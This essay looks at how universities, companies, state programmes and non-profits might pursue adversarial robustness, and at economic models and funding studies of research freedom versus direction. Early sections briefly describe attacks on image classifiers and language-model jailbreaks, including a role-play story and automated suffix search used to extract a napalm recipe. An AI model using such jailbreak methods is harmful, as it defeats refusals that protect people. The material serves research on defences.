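# How the organisation of research shapes large, goal-directed machine learning programmes

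## Adversarial robustness and the organisations that could pursue it

Much machine learning research comes from small teams that pick a question they can answer within months, publish the answer and move on. Some goals are poorly suited to this approach. They may need a directed programme, in which many people work on one stated problem for years under a manager who assigns staff and money to it. Universities, companies and governments differ in how readily they start directed programmes and how long they keep them going, and those differences may affect which goals the field reaches.

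Adversarial robustness is a good test case for that possibility. The term means how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers have pursued it for more than a decade and written thousands of papers, but they still cannot build an image classifier that resists deliberate interference as well as a person does.

### Attacks on images and on language models

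An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

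The changes were far from random. Training a model means calculating how its error would change if each internal weight moved a little, then moving the weights so that the error falls. An attacker runs the same calculation on the pixels and moves them so that the error rises. Goodfellow and colleagues kept only the direction of each pixel's effect and gave every pixel a step of the same size:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

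Here η is the change to the image, x the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the error that training tries to reduce, and ε the size of the step. ∇ₓ is the rate at which the error rises as each pixel value increases. A tiny ε is enough because an image contains so many values. If a model adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, the attack moves the total by εmn. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, though no single pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the changes it makes to the total mostly cancel out.

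Language models have a comparable weakness. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a napalm recipe, but some inputs, called jailbreaks, get the models to comply anyway. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a jailbreak in which the user says that their mother used to read them the recipe at bedtime. People write many jailbreaks by hand. Others come from a program that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, usually the string that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with words of agreement.

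### Measuring resistance

A model can be robust only against a specified kind of attacker. Researchers describe that attacker in a threat model, which covers what the attacker can change, what they know and what resources they have. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In one common threat model for images, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Early work also assumed that the attacker could feed pixel values directly into the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead passed adversarial images through a phone camera first, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

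Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that if a model's robust accuracy is 70%, an attacker who tries four times will probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%.

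The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a classifier of handwritten digits, and the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That was a large gain for an early attempt, but they measured it with one quick attack on one simple task, and the trained model still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes.

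Defences often do well against the attacks their designers had in mind and badly against others, so they need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini's talk included a demonstration on a defence from a leading security conference. The defended classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images. Its measured accuracy went up under the designers' own attack, a sign that the attack was broken. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

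Companies that offer language models can also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs for forbidden content. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that layered defences of this sort protect users, but object that such systems are hard for outsiders to test rigorously and that nobody can yet state formally how much security any current defence for language models provides.

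### Why robustness suits the question

For image classifiers the goal is unusually easy to state: give the altered picture the same label as the original. It is also easy to test, at least by the standards of computer security. People have to hunt for flaws in ordinary compiled software one by one, but the calculation that trains a classifier can also be used to attack it. Carlini claimed he could judge a new image defence within two days. An organisation that set out to solve this problem, and its funders, would therefore know whether it was succeeding.

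Progress is harder to measure with language models. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, that human experts still find the strongest attacks, and that companies change their models without announcing it. Even a true claim that jailbreaks have become harder may therefore be very difficult to check. The image problem is a better guide to research progress, while jailbreaks are better evidence of what companies will pay to fix.

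It also helps that the field is old enough to have spanned several generations of doctoral students, several rounds of grants and a few changes of corporate strategy. Attacks on spam filters go back to at least 2004, and the work on image classifiers to 2013. After some 9,000 papers, Carlini judged progress on the standard image problem "very limited".

The problem may need sustained engineering as well as ideas, though this is less certain. The argument is that a defence has to hold against every attack its threat model allows, so somebody has to build it, attack it adaptively, repair it and start again. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the non-profit FAR.AI, draws a parallel with cryptography, where codebreakers defeated each new cipher for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001,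 has withstood wide scrutiny. The parallel is encouraging but loose, because a property such as "looks like a panda" lacks the exact mathematical specification that a cipher has.

People manage the task, which is some reason to think a solution exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, far below the accuracy of the least informed person. But human vision is only partial proof, because *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) shows that people given very little time also misclassify some adversarial images.

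### Five places to do the work

Five kinds of organisation could take on a goal like this. The table gives the usual arrangement in each, from which individual organisations depart.

| Setting | Who pays | Who chooses the project | How long the money lasts | What earns promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Public grants, foundations, the university | The professor, often together with students | One grant at a time, commonly a few years | Papers, citations, further grants |
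| Company laboratory | The company, from revenue or investors' capital | Managers, who may leave researchers some freedom | As long as the work fits the company's plans | Value to the company's models and products; sometimes papers |
| State programme | Taxpayers, through an agency | An agency official, who funds outside teams | A fixed term of some years, sometimes with an early stop | Success of the programme for the official; the home employer's rules for the teams |
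| Independent non-profit | Donors | The director, within what donors will support | From one donation to the next | Standing with peers and funders |
| Volunteer collaboration | Nobody pays wages; sponsors may lend computers | Whoever is willing to do the work | Until interest fades | Nothing formal; a reputation that may lead to a job |

Universities offer researchers more freedom than companies do, but less money. In late 2025 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* put the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Academic computer science is "not structured to support that", said Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI. These limits explain why universities do not build the largest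 language models, but they restrict work on image robustness much less, because the standard test models are small and a university group can afford them.

Company researchers may have less freedom than they once did to pursue work without a commercial use. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the publication Transformer that there had been room for such research, but doubted that it would be as easy to protect now. An anonymous former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff that reviewed papers before release, and said that researchers avoided projects if they expected a refusal. This is one person's account of one company. If the same is true more widely, the record of cancelled projects will understate how much companies steer research.

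In a state programme, an official chooses the goal and researchers do the work. The official can insist on a single target, but most of the researchers keep their jobs at universities and companies, and after the programme ends their careers depend on what those employers reward.

Non-profits face less pressure to publish many papers or ship products, but they depend on donors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the effects of advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI has somewhat reduced the risk of relying on one donor, as the title of its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* indicates. A small group of donors can still make particular research topics fashionable.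 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, partly blamed the sentiments of one company's leaders and the grantmakers around it for a surge of research into the inner workings of models. A focused research organisation is a type of non-profit set up for a fixed term to solve one technical problem.

Volunteers have the most freedom, which is also a problem because nobody can order them to spend six months re-running other people's attacks.

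### Three explanations for slow progress

The first explanation is that incentives in both universities and companies discourage sustained work on goals like robustness. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a version of it in an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019). He worried that AI researchers had "almost gotten obsessed with producing flashy results" at the expense of rigorous science and engineering. Aeronautical engineers care a great deal about reliability and still have accidents with early designs. Gleave expected that a field without that focus would not build safe and reliable systems until strong outside or commercial pressure forced it to. He called this the sociological argument.

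Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* put the academic half of the charge more sharply. The post itself defends universities. It concedes that they are slow, bureaucratic and prone to publication races, but argues that the need to publish forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One commenter replied that the same need drives researchers towards whatever current systems allow and towards subproblems that can be solved quickly. Another observed that companies and governments, rather than academic groups, build rockets and ultra-precise telescope mirrors, and that much of the best work on the inner workings of neural networks had come from outside universities. A reply cited SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, as products of academia. The debate concerned AI safety as a whole and relied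 on examples each side had to hand, so it establishes little more than a plausible mechanism. It leaves open whether work on robustness, like building rockets, needs industrial organisation.

Gleave gave the second explanation in the same interview, which is that commercial pressure will produce the effort once failures cost money. He said that researchers want their technology to be useful, and that problems will attract "a huge amount of focus" once they become obvious. Self-driving cars, whose dangers are easy to see, already had a reasonably good safety record. When the interviewers asked him to weigh the reasons for his relative optimism, Gleave put 20% on researchers solving safety problems in the ordinary course of their work and another 15 to 20% on attention growing over time. He put the largest share, 40%, on doubt about the arguments for catastrophe, which is unrelated to incentives.

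FAR.AI's essay developed the commercial argument four years later. In 2023 few people were losing large sums to attacks on AI. Once a large part of the world economy ran on vulnerable systems, the essay argued, robustness could draw as much money as all of information security. It gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transformed the economy, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it never would be. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses, but they show how compatible the first two explanations are. Under both, too little effort goes into robustness before the losses arrive. They differ on whether the money will come in time and be spent on the right thing.

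Commercial pressure might not make systems secure in the worst case. Attackers also gain from a larger prize, as the essay acknowledges. And a company can satisfy customers who complain about frequent failures by making failures rare, which could be very profitable even if a determined attacker still had a way in. Rando and colleagues distinguish that kind of average improvement from worst-case security, which they say has barely improved.

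The third explanation is that the field lacks ideas, so reorganising it would change little. Among specialists, Rando and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that researchers spent a decade on image problems with clear goals, simple models and straightforward measures without solving them, and that language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. In its essay, FAR.AI likewise describes robustness as a crowded area with modest results, and expects the problem to persist without new algorithmic insights. There is also a technical reason to take this explanation seriously: as early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues suspected a tension between making models easy to train and making them resistant to attack, and a larger budget would not remove such a tension.

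Several participants in the forum debate reasoned in the same way about AI safety as a whole. One wrote that the field lacks agreed problems and methods because nobody has found the right ones, and that wanting them won't produce them. Another thought that progress at such a stage tends to come from one person or a close-knit group in constant conversation, and seldom from many people working through a list of simplified problems. Organisation still matters to some extent on this second view, since somebody has to pay the group and leave it alone. Rando and colleagues urge researchers to concentrate on formal, well-defined subproblems, and organisation matters there too, because what researchers choose to work on depends partly on what their employers and reviewers reward.

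If the third explanation is right and ideas are the bottleneck, a directed programme with ample money and freedom should stall at about the same point as scattered small groups. If such a programme got much further, and its defences withstood adaptive attacks, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

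## What economic models predict about research freedom and direction

A directed programme can get further than scattered small groups only if someone will fund it and its manager assigns researchers to better work than they would have chosen themselves. Economists have modelled both conditions. Most of their examples come from drugs and biotechnology, and they leave out a great deal, but the models show what would have to be true for direction to help with a goal like adversarial robustness.

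### Why firms underinvest in knowledge

*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), by Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, argued that firms turn down basic research projects whose total benefits to society would exceed their cost. Basic findings often turn out to be useful in many fields, but a firm sells into only a few, so it gains only part of the benefit of the research it pays for. Nelson also thought universities and public laboratories were better suited to such work because they were more accustomed to publishing their findings, as he recalled in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006).

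Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained the shortfall in research by the nature of information. Research is risky, and insuring researchers against failure weakens their motive to succeed. A large company with many small projects can partly insure itself. Information is also hard to keep private, because using it tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. A discovery also costs the same to make however many people use it, so any price high enough to reward the discoverer will keep some users away.

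Arrow's example was the discovery that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that purpose should pay the discoverer, and so should anyone whom the discovery prompts to test related metals. No workable patent law could enforce all those payments. The shortfall is worst for basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

A general method for making classifiers robust would present a similar problem to the heat-resistant metal. Competitors could copy it if a company published it, but if the company kept it secret, only its own customers would benefit and other researchers could not build on it.

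Firms do pay for some basic research. Private enterprises carried out more than 22% of basic research in the United States between 1993 and 1997, according to a National Science Foundation survey cited by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises the economist Nathan Rosenberg's reasons. A firm may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and basic research can advertise the firm's competence where a government is the main buyer. Terence Kealey went further in a 1996 book, arguing that research would do better with no government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, described his historical reading as wide but selective. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), on public support for computing research, acknowledged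 serious theoretical objections to subsidies but judged that the evidence still favoured the underinvestment argument.

That argument supports public money for research without settling who should choose the projects. A government could pay a company as easily as a university to do the work.

### Freedom against direction

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, compare research in universities and firms. They set underinvestment aside by assuming that people can own and sell an idea at any stage of its development. The remaining difference between a university and a firm is control rights, the power to decide which project a researcher works on and by what method. A university leaves that power with the scientist, but a firm cannot credibly promise to do so, because its manager will insist on the profitable method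 once it is clear which method is profitable.

In one economic model, an idea has to pass through a series of stages before it becomes a product. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which may complete the stage, or an alternative strategy, which cannot complete it but may be more interesting or prestigious. Nobody knows beforehand which strategy the scientist will prefer.

The version with one scientist uses five quantities. V is the value of passing the stage, and p is the chance that the practical strategy succeeds. α is the chance that the scientist prefers the practical strategy. R is the wage the scientist would accept to follow the strategy he or she prefers, and z is the extra pay that would make up for having to follow the other one.

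A university pays R but gets practical work only with probability α, so its expected payoff is

αpV − R

A firm always gets practical work. The scientist, however, foresees a chance of 1 − α of being overruled and asks for (1 − α)z on top of the basic wage. The firm's expected payoff is

pV − R − (1 − α)z

Subtracting the university's payoff from the firm's leaves (1 − α)(pV − z). Direction therefore beats freedom when pV is greater than z, or

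V > z/p

The threshold does not depend on the scientist's tastes, α, because an order has an effect and a cost only when the scientist would have done something else. However, α still determines how much is gained or lost by giving orders.

Suppose that R is $100,000, α is 0.8, z is $500,000 and p is 0.02. The firm must then pay $200,000, twice the university wage. If passing the stage is worth $10 million, the university's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.02 × $10 million − $100,000, or $60,000, and the firm's is zero. The two payoffs are equal if passing the stage is worth $25 million, and the firm's is higher if it is worth more.

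For an early stage, V means the expected profit from everything that follows. Aghion and colleagues imagined a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successes in a row. If the combined chance of the last nine is one in a thousand, passing the first stage is worth roughly $10 million, and giving researchers freedom is the better choice. By the last stage, the whole $10 billion depends on the next success, so wages hardly matter and it is more profitable to have everyone on the task. In the model, research therefore belongs in universities first and firms later, never the reverse, even if some stages are much harder than others. A long enough line of research cannot start in a firm, because the chance of reaching the end approaches zero while the firm still has to pay the first wages.

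Handing an idea to a firm too early can also lower its chance of success. In an eight-stage example where employers choose how many scientists to hire, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after one stage, it hires few people because its wage bill is higher, and the chance of success falls to 4.4%.

All of this depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. A 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern compared the offers that the same biologists received from different employers, and found that jobs with more freedom paid roughly 20 to 30% less. That gap is far smaller than the one in the worked example. If the firm has to pay only 25% more, z falls to $125,000 and direction is the better choice for projects worth more than $6.25 million. University research only starts to cover its own cost at that same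 value, so freedom is never the best choice for a project worth doing.

Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern could observe only scientists willing to consider both kinds of job, and that some others would refuse a directed job at almost any wage. The model also leaves out what firms pay the supervisors. Both points are reasonable, but they make the cost of direction hard to estimate. The gap between doctoral stipends and salaries at leading AI companies doesn't help much in estimating it either, because it compares students with experienced staff and reflects what companies can earn from those staff as well as any dislike of taking orders.

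The authors also relax the assumption that a firm simply dictates what its researchers do. A manager has to spend effort finding out which strategy is practical, and that effort is worth more as the payoff gets closer. Firms should therefore give researchers some freedom early on and tighten control as a product approaches. Jacob Hilton doubts that OpenAI could still protect research without a commercial use as easily as it once did. That would fit this pattern, though one person's impression is weak evidence for it.

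In another version of the model, a scientist who follows the alternative strategy sometimes starts a new line of research that is too far from market for a firm to pursue. If the expected value of such discoveries is b, directing the scientist is better only when pV exceeds z + b. With b at $500,000, the threshold in the worked example doubles to $50 million. As suggestive evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core line of business. This doesn't prove that universities would have done better with the same ideas, and economists later looked for a more direct test in mouse genetics.

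### When a firm cannot keep the value

Putting Nelson and Arrow's problem back into the model changes which projects it predicts will get done. The illustrative figures below, which are not from the 2008 article, keep the worked example's wages and probabilities but assume a firm captures only a tenth of the value it creates.

| Value of passing the stage | Free university research | Directed research, counting all the value | The firm's own profit if it captures a tenth |
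|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60,000 | $0 | −$180,000 |
| $25 million | $300,000 | $300,000 | −$150,000 |
| $50 million | $700,000 | $800,000 | −$100,000 |
| $100 million | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 | $0 |

At a value of $50 million, direction is worth $800,000 to society, compared with $700,000 for freedom, but a firm would lose $100,000 on the project and so declines it. Direction is the best arrangement from $25 million upwards, but no firm has a reason to provide it until the value reaches $100 million. A publicly funded directed programme might fill that gap, because a government can count benefits that a firm cannot charge for.

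The gain from filling it may be small. At $50 million, a directed programme adds only $100,000, because university scientists would do the useful work four times out of five without being told to. If they would do it only one time in five, freedom would yield $100,000 and direction $500,000. The case for a directed robustness programme therefore depends heavily on how often researchers left alone would choose the work the goal requires.

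Universities could try to get the same result with prizes. Persuading every scientist to do the practical work this way is expensive, because the prize must be large enough to attract those who don't want to do it, and those who would have done it anyway also collect it. With the figures above, the cost under Aghion and colleagues' formula is $500,000 per scientist, compared with $200,000 in a firm. Small prizes make more sense in their model because they can persuade scientists who only mildly dislike the practical work and leave the rest free to do other research.

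Governments have also had trouble buying research. In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, Charles Hitch of RAND described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, and the winner of a flying competition received a production contract. By the early 1960s, prototypes had become too expensive for companies to risk, so the Air Force typically chose between drawings and paid the winner's development costs. Companies had a strong incentive to promise too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposal, and the winner faced no further competition. Cost is less of an obstacle to building prototypes for image classifiers, so a robustness programme could ask for working defences and attack them before committing much money.

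### What researchers get rewarded for

Aghion and colleagues take scientists' tastes as given, but what people want to work on depends partly on what will get them a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of the work. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

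The formal argument assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't much mind how they divide it between tasks. Suppose the employer can measure one task but not another, and the result is worthless without the unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task makes an hour spent on it pay better than an hour spent on the other, so the employee moves all effort to the measured task. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home builders' contracts rarely reward finishing on time, because courtesy and attention to detail matter a great deal and are hard to write into a contract.

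In less extreme cases some bonus may be worthwhile. Its best size rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as effort on it increases. The bonus should be smaller the more the two tasks compete for the same hours and the more valuable the unmeasured one is.

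A hiring committee can count papers and citations more easily than the hours someone spent trying to break their own defence before publishing it. Those hours delay the paper and may destroy its main result, so rewarding publication would probably draw effort away from adaptive attacks on one's own work. As a remedy for such problems, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the job so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A programme could pay attackers for each defence they break, since others can check whether it was broken, and give the people who build defences a steady salary.

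Bad methods can spread even if nobody responds to incentives. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a level of care between 1 and 100, and more careful laboratories start fewer studies. One hypothesis in ten is true, and in the basic version only positive results get published. After every round, an older laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a high publication score, making small random changes.

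Selection strongly favours careless methods. By the model's formulas, a laboratory at the starting care level of 75 publishes about 0.08 findings a round, of which 36% are false. A laboratory at the lowest level publishes 0.68, of which 88% are false. Because careless laboratories publish almost nine times as many papers, their methods take over, as they did in the simulations.

Replication slowed the decline in care but did not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made replications easy to publish and set the penalty for a failed one at 100 times the value of the original paper. Care still fell to its lowest level, even when half of all studies were replications. A few careless laboratories were never checked, and they had the highest scores and the most imitators.

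Their evidence from real science is weaker than the simulation but supports the same conclusion. In 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, the average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over time. They also warn that people who spend years on a difficult problem may end up without jobs. This warning is more relevant to the concern about robustness than false results are.

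In machine learning, an adaptive attack tests a published defence in roughly the way a replication tests an experiment, and a skilled attacker may need only days. Checking every published defence is therefore more realistic than repeating every psychology experiment. But someone still has to do the checking, and the simulation gives a replication half the normal credit, which may be more than researchers would get in practice.

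*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers as well as authors. Authors choose between exploratory work and papers designed to be accepted, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgements from appearances. If papers designed for acceptance are easy to produce, they add to the reviewers' load and make quick judgements more tempting, which in turn makes such papers more likely to succeed. Under some conditions, a field can settle either into this cycle or into exploration with careful review, and a partial reform may not be enough to get it out of the cycle. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for 2026. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so the paper shows that a field could get stuck in this cycle but doesn't establish that ICLR has.

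### Tolerating early failure

New approaches usually do worse than established ones at first. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) examines how an employer should pay someone to try them anyway. In its model, an employee works for two periods and in each can use an old method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method initially seems less likely to succeed than the old one, but seems more likely to after one success.

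For example, suppose a researcher has two attempts. The old method works half the time, so using it twice gives one success on average. The new method has an initial chance q of working, and one success would raise its estimated reliability to 70%. A researcher who tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the old one can expect 0.5 + 1.2q successes. This is more than one if q is above about 42%, so trying the new method can be worthwhile even when it is more likely to fail than the old one.

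An employer who pays for early success leads workers to use the old method, because that method is more likely to succeed early. In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for a success in the first period. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for the early failure.

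Such a contract requires the employer to commit to both periods. If the employer can promise pay for only one period at a time, and the new method takes enough effort to use, no sequence of contracts will get the employee to try it. Researchers on short grants with frequent reviews may be in that position. Economists have tested the general idea on biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity.

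In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also gives researchers a reason to stay with the safe method. Any directed programme whose manager can stop work early faces the same risk. In the model, a researcher whose new method fails goes back to the old one and can still earn a reward later. A manager who stops a failed approach could preserve most of that protection only by continuing to fund the people who tried it.

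### How well the assumptions fit robustness

The freedom-versus-direction model assumes that everyone knows how many stages there are and what strategy might complete the next one. This fits robustness badly, because the goal for image classifiers is clear but nobody knows how many steps away it is or which kind of defence will lead there. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, described invention as an activity carried on under great uncertainty. In the 2006 reflections, Nelson added that people often cannot give a probability to the path that research later takes, because they cannot even imagine it. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Working out why led Shockley to a new theory and a Nobel Prize.

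Directing scientists is less useful when the manager does not know the right approach. If the manager in the worked example picks the useful strategy only 80% of the time, no more often than scientists do on their own, the firm pays a higher wage for the same chance of success. Direction is then worse than freedom, however valuable the goal is. *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2005) presents an earlier version of the model and extends it to a similar case, in which only the scientists can see which of two strategies is better. If they are allowed to experiment, whoever manages the later stages learns which one it is. A firm may instead order the strategy that looks better at the start and learn nothing about the other.

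A manager can direct research without choosing the method, though. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies, sharing all the results and dropping the less promising studies as evidence came in. This approach suits research on the robustness of image classifiers unusually well, because a manager who has no idea which defence will work can still find out quickly that one has failed. Testing is slower and less certain with language models, so the same manager would often have to guess whether a defence had failed.

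The model also assumes that a firm can own an idea completely. This is most realistic for protections tied to one company's product, such as a safeguard classifier whose details the company keeps secret, and least realistic for a general training method that anyone could use once it was published. Companies would therefore be expected to invest much more in protecting their own products than in general robustness, even if general robustness is worth more to society. Stronger patents would be a doubtful remedy. Nelson argues that they let the owner of a scientific finding shut out competing researchers, when rapid progress needs many people trying different things.

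The model also assumes that all scientists at a given stage prefer the same strategy. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues say that any positive correlation in tastes is enough, but that the result disappears if there are very many scientists with independent tastes. In the worked example, ten university scientists cost $1 million, and if their tastes are independent, on average eight of them choose the useful work. A firm would pay $1.6 million for eight scientists, so the university is cheaper whatever the goal is worth.

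Robustness research involves many people, so if their tastes were independent, enough of them should choose the tedious work without being told to. But researchers who compete for the same jobs and submit to the same conferences have good reason to want similar things. If reviewers prefer a new defence to a thorough test of an old one, the people who would gladly do the testing are the most likely to leave the field. Hiring more researchers who choose their own projects would then mostly add more of what the field already produces, and it would be useful to have a manager who could assign people to testing.

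## Evidence from other sciences on funding rules and team size

Economists have used records from biology, medicine and energy research to look for the effects of giving scientists freedom or direction. None of the studies below assigned scientists to funders at random. Most are quasi-experiments, which compare groups that circumstances treated differently, so the groups may not have been alike to begin with.

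### Patient funding in biology

Manso's model predicts that researchers will explore more if their employer tolerates early failure and rewards later success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this by comparing investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists who depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. HHMI chooses people more than projects and lets them change course. It renews more than 80% of its appointments, pays for two further years when it drops someone, and supports its investigators for a median of 16 years. The NIH reviewed its grantees more often and held them to goals agreed in advance.

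The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the appointment, after adjustment for the papers' age. Azoulay and colleagues took these flops as a sign of riskier research. The research blog Nintil later examined the estimates in detail.

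To make the groups comparable, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, past NIH money and high-impact papers written without a mentor. They then gave more weight to the prize winners with higher estimated chances. In a common version of this method, a prize winner with an estimated chance p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance gives a weight of 1 and a 10% chance gives a weight of 1/9. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. This removes any constant gap between the groups, but not a difference in how fast they were already improving.

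Nintil's main objection is that the HHMI group was stronger from the start. The table shows the HHMI group's output and NIH funding as multiples of the prize winners', before any weighting.

| Average per scientist | Before appointment | End of career |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

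Weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. HHMI interviews its candidates, and the recorded characteristics explained only 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. Some prize winners may also have owed their early success to luck, in which case their results would have slipped back towards the average while the HHMI group kept improving. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline. In a version of the calculation that is less sensitive to such trends, the rise in top papers is 43%.

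Azoulay and colleagues accept that HHMI's judges may have recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway. They respond that the two groups' earlier work was about equally novel, and that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not apply on their own. They also argue that a committee that merely picked winners would not produce more flops. But flops rose by 35% and total output by 39%, which is roughly what one would expect if the scientists simply published more. The evidence from the papers' keywords is also weak. HHMI investigators used newer keywords, but by Nintil's reading the difference was about 0.027 years, or ten days.

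The study makes it plausible that patient funding helps very able scientists produce more important work, though the increase is probably smaller than 96%. It cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effects of the money, time and prestige that came with it. The difference from ordinary grants may also have narrowed, because fewer than 10% of the NIH's standard project grants now run for three years or less.

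The NIH Director's Pioneer Award gives people with bold ideas about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation that Nintil reviews compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with finalists, similar NIH grantees, HHMI investigators and random sets of ordinary grants. In it, 94 experts rated 1,923 of the groups' best papers, and they rated the Pioneers' work well above that of similar grantees and slightly below that of HHMI investigators. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and more citations in total. The finalists were not a clean comparison group because they had weaker records than the winners.

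About 80% of unsuccessful applicants still carried out at least part of the research they had proposed, using other grants or no grant.

### Opening up research tools

HHMI's funding combines several advantages, whereas a dispute over laboratory mice mainly changed access to a tool. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) studied two ways of engineering mice. In knock-out mice, scientists switch off a chosen gene throughout the animal. The Cre-lox method, developed by the chemical company DuPont, lets them switch genes on in particular types of cell. Both methods were patented, but the owner of the knock-out patent never enforced it against academics, while DuPont restricted what they could do with Cre-lox.

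In 1998 DuPont and the NIH agreed to relax those restrictions. The economists tracked the papers that, by the end of 2005, had cited 28 original articles on Cre-lox mice and 1,895 on knock-out mice. The general growth of genetics affected both methods, but only Cre-lox became easier to use. If Cre-lox research grew faster than knock-out research after 1998, the agreement was the likely reason.

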